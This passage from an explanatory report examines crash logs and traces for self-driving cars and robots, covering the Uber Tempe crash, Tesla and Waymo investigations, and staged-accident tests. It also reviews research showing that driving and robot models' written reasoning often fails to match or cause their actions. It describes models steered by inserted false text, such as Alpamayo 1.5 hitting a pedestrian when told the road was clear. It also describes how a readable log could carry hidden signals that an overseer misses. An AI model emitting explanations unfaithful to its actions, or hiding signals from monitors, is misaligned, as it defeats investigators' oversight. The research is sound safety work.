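| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Label stays the same |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane | Label changes several times |
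| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Label changes |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label stays the same |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer to the right of her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
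| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The label "pedestrian" never appears in the record.

### Why did a changed label matter?

The software failed to recognise the woman who died as a person, but the way it handled each change of label was a more serious problem. A car should also avoid vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects, and this one had been detecting something in the road for more than five seconds.

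NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, explains that the software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, which was the list of places where the software had already detected it. The goal depended on the label, so a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was expected to continue along that lane, while an object labelled "other" had no goal. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one.

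At 4.2 seconds, for example, the label changed from "other" to "vehicle". With no earlier positions to compare, the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. By 3.9 seconds it had a short history, which it combined with the goal for vehicles to predict that the object would drive along the left lane. Then the label changed again and the software lost the history, though the woman had been walking towards the car's lane the whole time.

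The same rule explains the failed plan at 1.5 seconds. The software treated her as a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds the plan no longer worked.

The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to notice real emergencies, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded the alert and planned to slow down gradually.

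A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the lost history may have kept the car from stopping in time. Within those two limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. It was nearly 50 metres from the point of impact when the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before the collision, but only about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. If the software had predicted her path correctly at 2.6 seconds and the brakes had responded at once, the car would have had barely enough room to stop.

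Investigators could not have learned any of this from the labels alone, because a program that kept the tracking history through every change could have logged the same sequence. The predicted paths offer a clue, since "stationary" keeps appearing after a change, but investigators would have had to guess the rule. They needed Uber's account of the design, just as Winikoff's debugger needed the plan library to explain why an agent reached for a second block.

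The car slowed from 44.8 to 43.8 mph between 4.2 and 1.5 seconds before impact because it was approaching a right turn on its planned route, which was recorded in the log. Without the logged plan, the speed record could also have misled investigators into thinking the software was responding cautiously to something ahead.

### Why did the software say "bicycle"?

The log shows when the label became "bicycle", but not why. The label was plausible, since the woman was pushing a bicycle, but the NTSB's documents do not identify what in the laser data produced it or why it changed to "other" about a second later.

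The NTSB says the software never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. This fits poorly with the agency's own description of the design, in which the software could predict a path for someone crossing mid-block if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. The missing rule for jaywalkers explains why such a person had no assigned goal, but not why the classifier chose "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" over "pedestrian".

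Uber could fix the tracking problem without answering that question. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, so repeated relabeling would do less harm. It also removed the one-second suppression and allowed emergency braking even when a collision was unavoidable.

At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. It told the NTSB that the new version correctly classified the woman when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much the tracking fix contributed. Uber could have tested that by running the crash version with only the tracking rule changed.

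The investigation also relied on Uber for the data and a playback of the sensor readings, and the company's chief of staff for self-driving sat on the NTSB's vehicle automation group, as did a Volvo representative. Investigators found that the speeds and other movements in Uber's log matched records from Volvo's own control modules. Those modules did not record how Uber's software classified the woman, so they could not confirm the labels in Uber's log.

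The belief record also explained only part of the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause, and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. The evidence about the operator came from other sources. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators she had been interacting with the tablet that displayed information from the driving software, but its data showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

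The XC90 came with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo used the car's known speed and position to simulate the crash with that braking turned on, testing 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

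### The Tesla trial

Uber gave its record to investigators, but after a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, the record became part of the dispute. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, sped through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car had made what Tesla called a "collision snapshot". According to Electrek (2025), whose account draws on the trial transcript and is hostile to Tesla, the snapshot contained video, messages from the car's internal network and crash-recorder data. The car uploaded it within about three minutes, and only Tesla then had access to it until a hacker recovered the data, which the company had said it did not have.

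The plaintiffs' lawyers considered a video of the crash, overlaid with data from the Autopilot computer, their most important evidence, according to a CBS News report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tesla Had Fatal Crash Recording*. Jurors learned from the recovered data that the car had registered the pedestrians but did not brake for them, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash*.

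This ruled out the explanation that the system had failed to detect anyone. It did not establish why the car did not brake or how much of the blame belonged to the driver, George McGee, who admitted that his phone had distracted him. A system can detect a pedestrian but not predict a collision, as the Tempe record shows, or predict a collision but lack the authority to brake. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news report on the case, reports that the award was $242.57 million and that the judge refused a new trial.

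Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported in November that Tesla had asked an appeals court to set the verdict aside. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash.

A company that holds the record can also use it to defend itself. After a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila, the driver said the car's self-driving software had been on. IBTimes UK reports that Tesla's head of AI software replied on X that vehicle data showed the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. That may be correct, but outsiders can't check it from a summary posted by one side in a lawsuit. With the original log, they could easily check the pedal reading.

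### Two Waymo investigations

NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists only four cases as of April 2026. The investigations of the Tempe crash and a 2017 crash involving a slow-moving shuttle in Las Vegas are complete. The other two involve driverless Waymo cars. The list does not include the October 2023 collision in San Francisco in which a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

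In one of the Waymo cases, the car's uncertainty appeared in a question it sent to Waymo's remote staff. On 12 January 2026, the car had stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the question was "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

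This exchange partly serves as a semantic execution trace. It shows that the software took the bus into account, requested the relevant information, and received a false answer before the car moved. Video showed that the stop arms were still out, so investigators did not have to rely on Waymo's account of the scene.

The published exchange does not include the image that the employee saw, which would help explain the wrong answer. It also does not show what the car would have done without an answer. If the car would have driven on after a few seconds anyway, better training for remote staff would not solve the problem.

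Other incidents suggest that one bad answer was not the only problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. Waymo had updated the software on all affected cars by November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked. Waymo says that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. Investigators could learn a lot by checking whether the cars in the other incidents also requested help, and what answers they received.

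In the second case, the public has only the company's description of its record. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the collision from the car's cameras and a school surveillance camera. The girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and ran across the road through the gap in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her.

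In a statement quoted by the radio station KBAR, Waymo said that its technology "immediately detected the individual as soon as they began to emerge". This is a claim about the software's beliefs, and investigators could check it against the log. They would need the time of the first detection, the label, the predicted path and the time of the brake command. They could compare these with the moment the girl first became visible on video. The NTSB's preliminary report contains none of these log entries.

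The two federal agencies also describe the scene differently. In the document that opened its own investigation, NHTSA (2026) says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later placed her between two cars queued at a stop sign. The difference could matter when judging the car's behaviour, because a line of stationary cars outside a school gives a driver reason to expect children. A log could show whether the software had registered the queue and the school, and whether either had affected the car's speed.

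### Staging an accident to test the record

The organisers of a staged accident know what happened, so they can check the investigators' conclusion against a known answer, which nobody has after a real accident. RoboTIPS, a British research project, therefore used staged accidents to try out its ethical black box together with a procedure for investigating accidents.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure in which investigators gather evidence, establish the facts, draw conclusions and, if necessary, recommend changes. They establish causes through "why-because analysis", drawing a graph that links each outcome to the events behind it. They test a link by asking whether the outcome would still have happened without the earlier event. The graph also includes "unevents", things that should have happened but did not.

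The researchers illustrate this with a fictional accident. Rose, an elderly woman, climbs on a chair, falls, and lies on the floor while her care robot wanders about without calling for help. The robot's black box has no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its camera and navigation sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. A cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors.

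The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm for several reasons. The simple test of causes is hard to apply here because working sensors alone would not have saved Rose, as the robot also needed the hub to send an alert. Investigators have to consider the failures together, as with the warehouse robot that had both a pedestrian in front of it and a low battery. The example explains the method but does not test it, because the researchers wrote the accident, the evidence and the solution themselves.

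Staging such an accident with people is difficult. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) note in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* that each participant must give up at least a day, and that seeing someone apparently hurt could cause real distress. During the pandemic, the project therefore had volunteers play witnesses online.

The first full pilot took place in Bristol in April 2022, with a humanoid robot called Pepper and a male character, "Ross", in place of Rose. Five colleagues played Ross, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex, and only the one playing Ross knew the whole scenario. Two researchers from Oxford, who had been told nothing about the accident, inspected the scene and the robot, interviewed everyone and studied the black box data. Project researcher Alan Winfield reports on his blog that they correctly worked out the robot's part in the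 accident, even though some testimony was unreliable. He withheld the details because the team planned to repeat the scenario with new volunteers, so outsiders cannot judge how much the black box contributed.

### The exoskeleton case

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later staged accident that is better documented. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift heavy boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps working alone. A box then falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious.

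Volunteers acted this out in February 2024. Two investigators who had not seen the scenario then inspected the scene and interviewed Paul, Mike, a second supervisor, a senior manager, the paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer before they examined the black box. It was set up to record 12 values every second, including muscle-sensor readings, the signals that activated the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The muscle-sensor readings were missing because of an unplanned fault.

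| Question | What the witnesses said | What the black box showed | Investigators' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said yes, Paul said no | No arm movement during the scuffle | Possibly not, but they could not be sure |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding; the manager thought he was too upset to control it | Every value dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power |

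The conclusion about the power was correct, since the organisers had disconnected it as part of the plan. The log let the investigators settle a disagreement that they could not settle from the interviews. Without it, they might have accepted the manager's theory and blamed Paul's temper for a machine failure.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence of the power loss", but later in the same paper they recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The investigators had Paul's account to support the conclusion that the robot had lost power, but an unconscious or dead victim could not have given one.

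The record of the scuffle lacked the muscle readings that might have shown whether Paul had tried to push. The recorder also took readings a second apart, so it may have missed any quick shove that began and ended between two of them. The investigators were right to express little confidence in their conclusion.

Their recommendations included that the exoskeleton should not freeze under load when it loses power, and that an alarm should warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail. The second recommendation came from the fault that the organisers had not planned as part of the accident.

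A single performance with two investigators can show that a procedure is workable and reveal practical problems, but not how often investigators reach the right answer. No second team tried to solve the same case without the black box, so how much it improves their chances is also unknown. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, was an expert in accident investigation and a co-author of the 2020 procedure, so a factory safety officer reading the log for the first time might have had more trouble.

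Even these investigators found the data hard to interpret. They had no exoskeleton specialist and asked for software that could plot the values or play them back. The recorder held sensor values and motor signals but no readable statements such as "load detected" or "power lost". The experiment therefore tested a log like a flight recorder's. RoboTIPS could use the same method to test a semantic execution trace by giving one team the readable beliefs and another only the raw values.

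In the debriefing, the investigators said they should have looked at the black box before interviewing anyone, because they could then have asked more specific questions. They also saw a danger in this, because a log can be persuasive but incomplete, and an investigator who has already read it may stop looking for what it leaves out.

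## What does the trace miss when a neural network makes the decision?

Uber's software used its labels to predict where the woman in Tempe was going, so the log could help explain why the car did not brake in time. When a neural network chooses the action, its log may contain similar labels, but the action does not have to depend on them.

### Where the causal chain leaves the log

Engineers could build a delivery robot in three ways, and the log would lose track of the causes at a different point in each.

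| Design | What the log can contain | Where the causal chain leaves the log |
|---|---|---|
| A network labels objects, and written rules choose the action | Sensor data, labels, the rule that applied, the action | Between the image and the label |
| One network produces an action and, beside it, a readable label or sentence | Sensor data, the label or sentence, the action | Between the image and the label, and again between the label and the action |
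| An end-to-end policy turns sensor data directly into actions | Sensor data and the action | Everywhere between the image and the action |

Many vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in images and text and produce movements, follow the design in the middle row. Some write a chain of thought first. AutoVLA, a driving model, produces its reasoning and then its planned path as one sequence, so the reasoning can influence the path. In OmniDrive, another driving model, the part that predicts the path receives no input from the written reasoning, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). OmniDrive's written reasoning therefore cannot have caused the path, even when the two agree.

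Commercial systems can mix the designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the components of the company's driving software pass each other "embeddings", lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. The software also produces readable objects, attributes and road elements, which Waymo uses to check the software's decisions, run simulations and evaluate the driving. A log of these outputs would show what the software detected, but the car's path could depend on information found only in the embeddings.

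### Four ways the record can fail

An end-to-end neural network may produce no symbol for the trace to record. If a robot controlled by one swerves into a wall, the log contains the camera images and the steering command. An investigator can see what was in front of the camera, but the network produced no explicit interpretation of it to log. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the difficulty of understanding such decisions as a reason not to build a purely end-to-end system.

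A symbol may also appear in the log without having driven the action. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and generates a text plan before each short burst of movement. When the plan was to release an object, the gripper opened in 8.7 per cent of cases and closed in 23.7 per cent. A log entry such as "releasing the bowl" would therefore be a poor guide to what the gripper did, let alone why.

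A wrong symbol produces a log that is orderly but false. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving model called ORION at simulated traffic lights. Within 10 metres of a red light, when ORION's text mentioned the light, it gave the right colour only 54 per cent of the time. If the car ran the light, the log could read "light green, therefore proceed". As with the plastic sheet mistaken for a pedestrian, an investigator would have to check the image to find the error.

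Finally, the trace's vocabulary may have no term for the feature that influenced the decision. For example, a robot's ontology might include pedestrians, their positions and their speeds, but not whether they are looking at a phone. If its network has learned to slow down for distracted people, the log would read "pedestrian, 4 m, walking" both when the robot slowed for a distracted person and when it drove normally past an attentive one, which would make the robot look inconsistent. Waymo had a version of this problem when programmers chose the attributes that described each object. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes the explanation that a scene's richness is "very hard to engineer". Waymo's model therefore now learns its own way of representing objects.

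### Two robots with the same log

Suppose a delivery robot is moving along a polished hotel corridor. It logs "person at 1.5 m" and stops, and a guest walking behind trips over it. In one version of the robot, the stop depends on the label. In the other, the control network has learned to stop when a bright reflection appears on the floor ahead, because reflections and people usually appeared together in its training data. The corridor contains both a person and that person's reflection, so the logs are identical:

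person at 1.5 m → STOP

The difference matters for the next guest, because a robot that uses the reflection may stop for an empty patch of wet floor but drive into someone standing on carpet. By the diagnosability test, the log does not establish the cause. Better timestamps or a hash chain would not help, since every entry is accurate and nobody has altered the log.

An engineer can tell the robots apart by loading the saved image into the same software, changing one thing and running the software again. The table includes a third robot, which stops for either cue.

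| What the engineer changes | Robot that uses the label | Robot that uses the reflection | Robot that stops for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | STOP | STOP | STOP |
| The label, from "person" to "clear" | GO | STOP | STOP |
| The reflection, erased from the image while the label stays "person" | STOP | GO | STOP |
| Both | GO | GO | GO |

The engineer has to hold the label fixed while erasing the reflection. The detector may use the reflection to find the person, so erasing it could also remove the label, and then the robot that uses the label would drive on too. The third robot drives on only if both causes are removed, like the earlier robot with both a pedestrian ahead and a low battery.

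Old logs might contain a hint, such as a time the robot failed to stop for someone on carpet. Finding one takes luck, because the person and the reflection must have appeared separately before.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a formal version of this test. For a single label, their condition amounts to

P(action | do(label = x), image) = P(action | label = x)

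where "do" means that someone sets the label by hand. Once the label is set, the image must make no further difference to the action. Foutter and colleagues apply the condition to a whole chain, from a description of the scene to a justification, a manoeuvre and a path. If someone changes the manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the image must not pull it back into its lane.

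They prove that a model that meets the condition always produces a consistent trace. But a model can also write a consistent trace without meeting the condition, if it calculates the action in some other way. The condition is also very strict. A robot that used the label to decide whether to stop and the image to decide how hard to brake would fail it, even though its log would correctly explain why it stopped.

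### How often do the words match the movement?

Researchers have compared what vision-language-action models write with what they then do:

| Model | What the researchers compared | How often they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Stated and actual changes of speed in simulated scenes (Nguyen and colleagues) | 74 to 100%, depending on the scene and distance |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | The same | 13 to 100% |
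| AutoVLA | Stated direction, left or right, and the side where the planned path ended (Manalu and colleagues) | 187 of 202 scenes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | The same, on different scenes | 71 of 155 scenes |
| DeepThinkVLA | Stated intention to grasp or release, and finger movement (Karnik and colleagues) | 9.0%; another 14.9% moved the opposite way and 76.1% did not move |

These numbers would lead an investigator to trust ORION and AutoVLA and distrust the others, although some of the mismatches are not evidence of misleading text. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, often still produced text calling for slowing down after the car had almost stopped, and Nguyen and colleagues counted this as a mismatch. DeepThinkVLA writes new text for every ten movements, so its text may describe grasping a bowl well before its fingers need to close. That could explain many of the cases with no movement,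 but it is unlikely to explain fingers that moved the wrong way.

In the test of direction, Manalu and colleagues looked only at where the path ended, so a car that swerved left around a van and returned to its lane could count as a mismatch. Even so, Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction was almost useless for predicting where the car would go, because its "left" and "right" paths ended a median of one centimetre apart.

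The text and the path can also agree because both follow the same input. AutoVLA, for example, receives a driving instruction as part of its input. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path may both follow it without either influencing the other.

### Does changing the words change the movement?

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber AV Labs took a passage that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a simulated drive along an empty road. The distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds fell in 81.9 per cent of steps, and the average change was 0.44 metres. When they shuffled the words of the passage into nonsense, the planned distance fell in 81.4 per cent of steps, and the average change was 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original passage.

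ORION's text therefore affects the path, but apparently not through its meaning. This makes ORION a real counterpart to the robot that stops for a reflection, since its log almost always gives a fitting reason that explains little. The result also exposes a weakness in some measures of faithfulness. *Fast ECoT* (2025), for example, makes a robot model act after only part of its reasoning and treats a larger shift in the action as a sign of greater faithfulness. A model that responded to the word "depicts" could therefore score well.

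Alpamayo 1.5, which agreed with its own text less often, responded to the meaning of inserted text. On the same empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting text about a stopped car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text, and the planned path did not change. Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real driving, so the artificial images may have made it rely more on words. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

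Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on recordings of real driving. They changed the decision stated in the model's text and measured how far its path moved, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Changing the decision moved the path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, the average was about 3 per cent, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect of almost 16 per cent.

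They conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled, but they compare against blanking every camera, which is a drastic change. The strongest rewrite moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, a difference that could determine whether a car hits a pedestrian.

The same researchers also edited the images to remove objects that the models had given as reasons, such as a truck blocking the lane, and let the models write new text. The new text never treated the removed object as present. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

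A driving model might plan its path from the car's motion and route rather than from the reasoning it writes. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on about 50,000 samples of real driving with written reasoning. When they replaced the decision in one model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, its planning score went from 92.56 to 92.39. A model that received only the car's current motion, past positions and route, with no images, and wrote no reasoning scored 92.92.

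Those inputs were the shortcut. When the researchers mirrored the car's past sideways movement, the text still described the correct turn, but in every sample they inspected, the plan turned the opposite way. The score covers three seconds of driving, and cars usually keep moving much as they were, so a model can score well by extending the car's recent path. After a crash, such a model's log might contain a sensible account of the traffic, even though that account had almost no effect on the steering.

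### One model, two opposite results

Two experiments on DeepThinkVLA seem to contradict each other. Karnik and colleagues replaced its text in 100 simulated episodes. The arm succeeded in 86 per cent of episodes with its own text, 89 with corrected text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) swapped the names of objects in the text, for example changing "stove" to "cream cheese box", and success fell from 97.3 to 76.5 per cent.

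They also ran the reverse test, in which the instruction named the wrong object, and the arm succeeded in only 11.5 per cent of episodes. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model had written for the correct one, success rose to 59.3 per cent. The inserted reasoning must have influenced the action, because nothing else in the input identified the goal.

The results probably differ because the experiments changed different things in different settings. All ten of Trinh and colleagues' tasks took place in one scene, so the words had to identify the goal. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene or a shared goal made the words less necessary, swapping the names lowered performance by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the arm could still get the goal from it when the arm's text was gibberish.

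In this model, the text can help determine which object the arm acts on, but it is a poor guide to what the gripper does next. If the trace reads "the bowl is above the plate, releasing it now", an investigator could give some weight to "bowl" but very little to "releasing".

Results also vary from scene to scene. Karnik and colleagues used a second model to correct Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as it wrote, and collisions in 300 difficult simulated clips fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. But *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model contradictory reasons in a single scene, and its path did not change. A general finding that a model's text affects its driving is therefore weak evidence about one crash, and the investigator has to repeat the test with the inputs from that crash.

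### Can designers force decisions through readable states?

Defenders of auditable architectures can reasonably reply that designers should not let the action bypass the readable state. Temel's TRACE allows neural networks for perception but requires each module to expose its detected objects, belief updates and candidate actions. Temel notes that most modern robot software already keeps such information for debugging. If the hotel robot's planner received only a list of labelled objects, a reflection could affect the stop only by changing that list, and the log would show the change.

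However, a system can expose a readable state and still use other information to make its decision. Waymo's software produces readable objects but also passes embeddings between its parts. An auditor would have to check what the planner receives as well as what the log contains.

It is hard to establish how much readability reduces performance. Temel acknowledges that readable control programs extracted from trained networks typically perform worse than the networks, but does not compare TRACE's driving with that of an end-to-end policy. Waymo rejects a single black box, but it also found that software divided into many specialised modules became unmaintainable, and it prefers to let data determine what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". It gives no figure for how much a readable interface reduces performance. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports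 that Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on single end-to-end systems, so Waymo also has a commercial interest in arguing against them.

Training may be an easier way to make a model's reasoning faithful. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for keeping its observations, reasoning and path consistent. Its faithfulness score was 4 per cent higher than with an existing method of aligning words and actions, and its driving remained competitive. But the reward measured consistency, and they had proved that consistency cannot show that the reasoning produced the path.

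In *Do What You Say* (2025), Karnik and colleagues describe a more direct use of the text, in which the robot considers several candidate actions and selects one that follows its written plan. The plan then influences which action the robot takes, but the log still does not show why the network wrote that plan.

Even a strict interface may not carry the whole decision in readable form. If engineers train the detector and the planner together, the detector could learn to output a distance of 1.51 metres instead of 1.50 whenever it detects a reflection, and the planner could learn to respond to the last digit. Someone reading the log would see an ordinary distance and miss the signal. Rounding the numbers or training the two parts separately would reduce this risk.

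With a strict interface, the log contains everything the planner used, but a vocabulary that is too small makes the robot less capable. For example, a planner that receives only "pedestrian, 4 m, walking" cannot tell that the pedestrian is looking at a phone, so it cannot slow down for that reason.

Making a car's driving depend on the model's readable state also makes errors in that state more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text into Alpamayo 1.5 saying that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car always stopped without the inserted text, but hit the pedestrian in all four trials with it. When the pedestrian was in the middle of the road, the car hit them in three of four trials. When a stopped car blocked the lane, it stopped every time, whatever the text. ORION's path depends so little on what its text means that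 the model is better protected against false statements in the text, but this also makes the text a poor explanation of its driving.

Waymo deals with this by having the learned driver propose a path and a separate layer check it against physical limits and traffic laws. When the layer rejects a path, a log could record which limit or law the path would have broken. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, so some rejections may be hard to explain too. If the layer approves a path and the car hits someone, the log can show which checks the path passed, but not why the learned driver proposed it.

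## Can a neural network's internal state be recovered after an incident?

If investigators can't tell from a robot's log why its network produced an action, they can examine the network itself. As a neural network processes an input, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The network computes the action from these numbers, so the information that determined the action must be among them. But the numbers have no labels, and many may have had no effect on the action.

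Investigators can try to read facts out of the activations, or they can run the network again with something changed and see whether the action changes too.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one chosen fact out of a network's activations. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

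p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and a probe for "the gripper is holding the bowl" has the weights 1, −0.5 and 2, and the constant −1.5. The total is 2 + 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the probe gives a probability of 88 per cent that the gripper is holding the bowl.

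Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained such probes on OpenVLA, an open robot model that turns a camera image and an instruction directly into a movement. They collected five successful simulated runs of each of ten tasks in which an arm picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. At every time step, they saved the activations from 33 points in the network and used the simulator's data to determine which of 236 statements were true, such as "bowl 1 is on plate 1" or "the gripper has grasped bowl 1". They trained 66 probes, one for objects and one for actions at each point.

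Neighbouring frames of a run are almost identical, so the researchers put each run entirely in either the training set or the test set. They also dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of frames. In most layers, the probes for the remaining statements were right more than 90 per cent of the time.

The decoded statements went to DIARC, a cognitive architecture (a program that reasons with explicit symbols and rules). After a run, a user can drag a slider back to any step and see the camera image beside the statements. The display looks much like a semantic execution trace, although OpenVLA did not output any of the statements.

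The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Lu and colleagues warn that their tasks made probing easy, because only the two bowls changed places between tasks and the destination was always the same plate. A useless probe can also score well. The filter would have kept a statement that was true in 5 per cent of frames, and a probe that always answered "false" would be right about that statement 95 per cent of the time.

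The training labels are a bigger problem for an investigator. They came from the simulator, so the probes learned to predict what was true in the scene, which is not always what the network's state represents. The two rarely differ in a successful run. After an accident, though, a probe might indicate that the bowl was grasped while the video shows an empty gripper. Either the network's internal state was wrong or the probe was, and an investigator can't tell which if the probe was trained and tested only on successful runs. A fairer test would include failed runs in which the experimenters deliberately misled the network.

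A probe's failure to find a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* points out that a network may represent one concept in several ways, and a probe trained on some contexts can miss the representations used in others.

Researchers have since extended probing to quantities that change during a movement. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses linear probes to monitor π0.5, another robot model, while it runs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear probe on suitable activations can recover how a physical quantity would change under a proposed series of actions. An investigator could use such a probe to check whether the network's state contained information that predicted the collision.

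### Present in the network, absent from the decision

A probe detects information in the activations whether or not later layers use it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instructed robots to fetch a different object from the one that normally went with the scene. The new object was visible and within reach.

| Model and setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the usual object |
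|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the requested object almost perfectly. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but π0.5 picked up the tomato sauce both times. Its choice of target probably depended on the scene and hardly at all on the instruction. A trace built from the probes would still have contained "target: BBQ sauce" for the second run. An investigator reading it might conclude that the robot had registered the instruction but confused two similar containers, and recommend a better camera.

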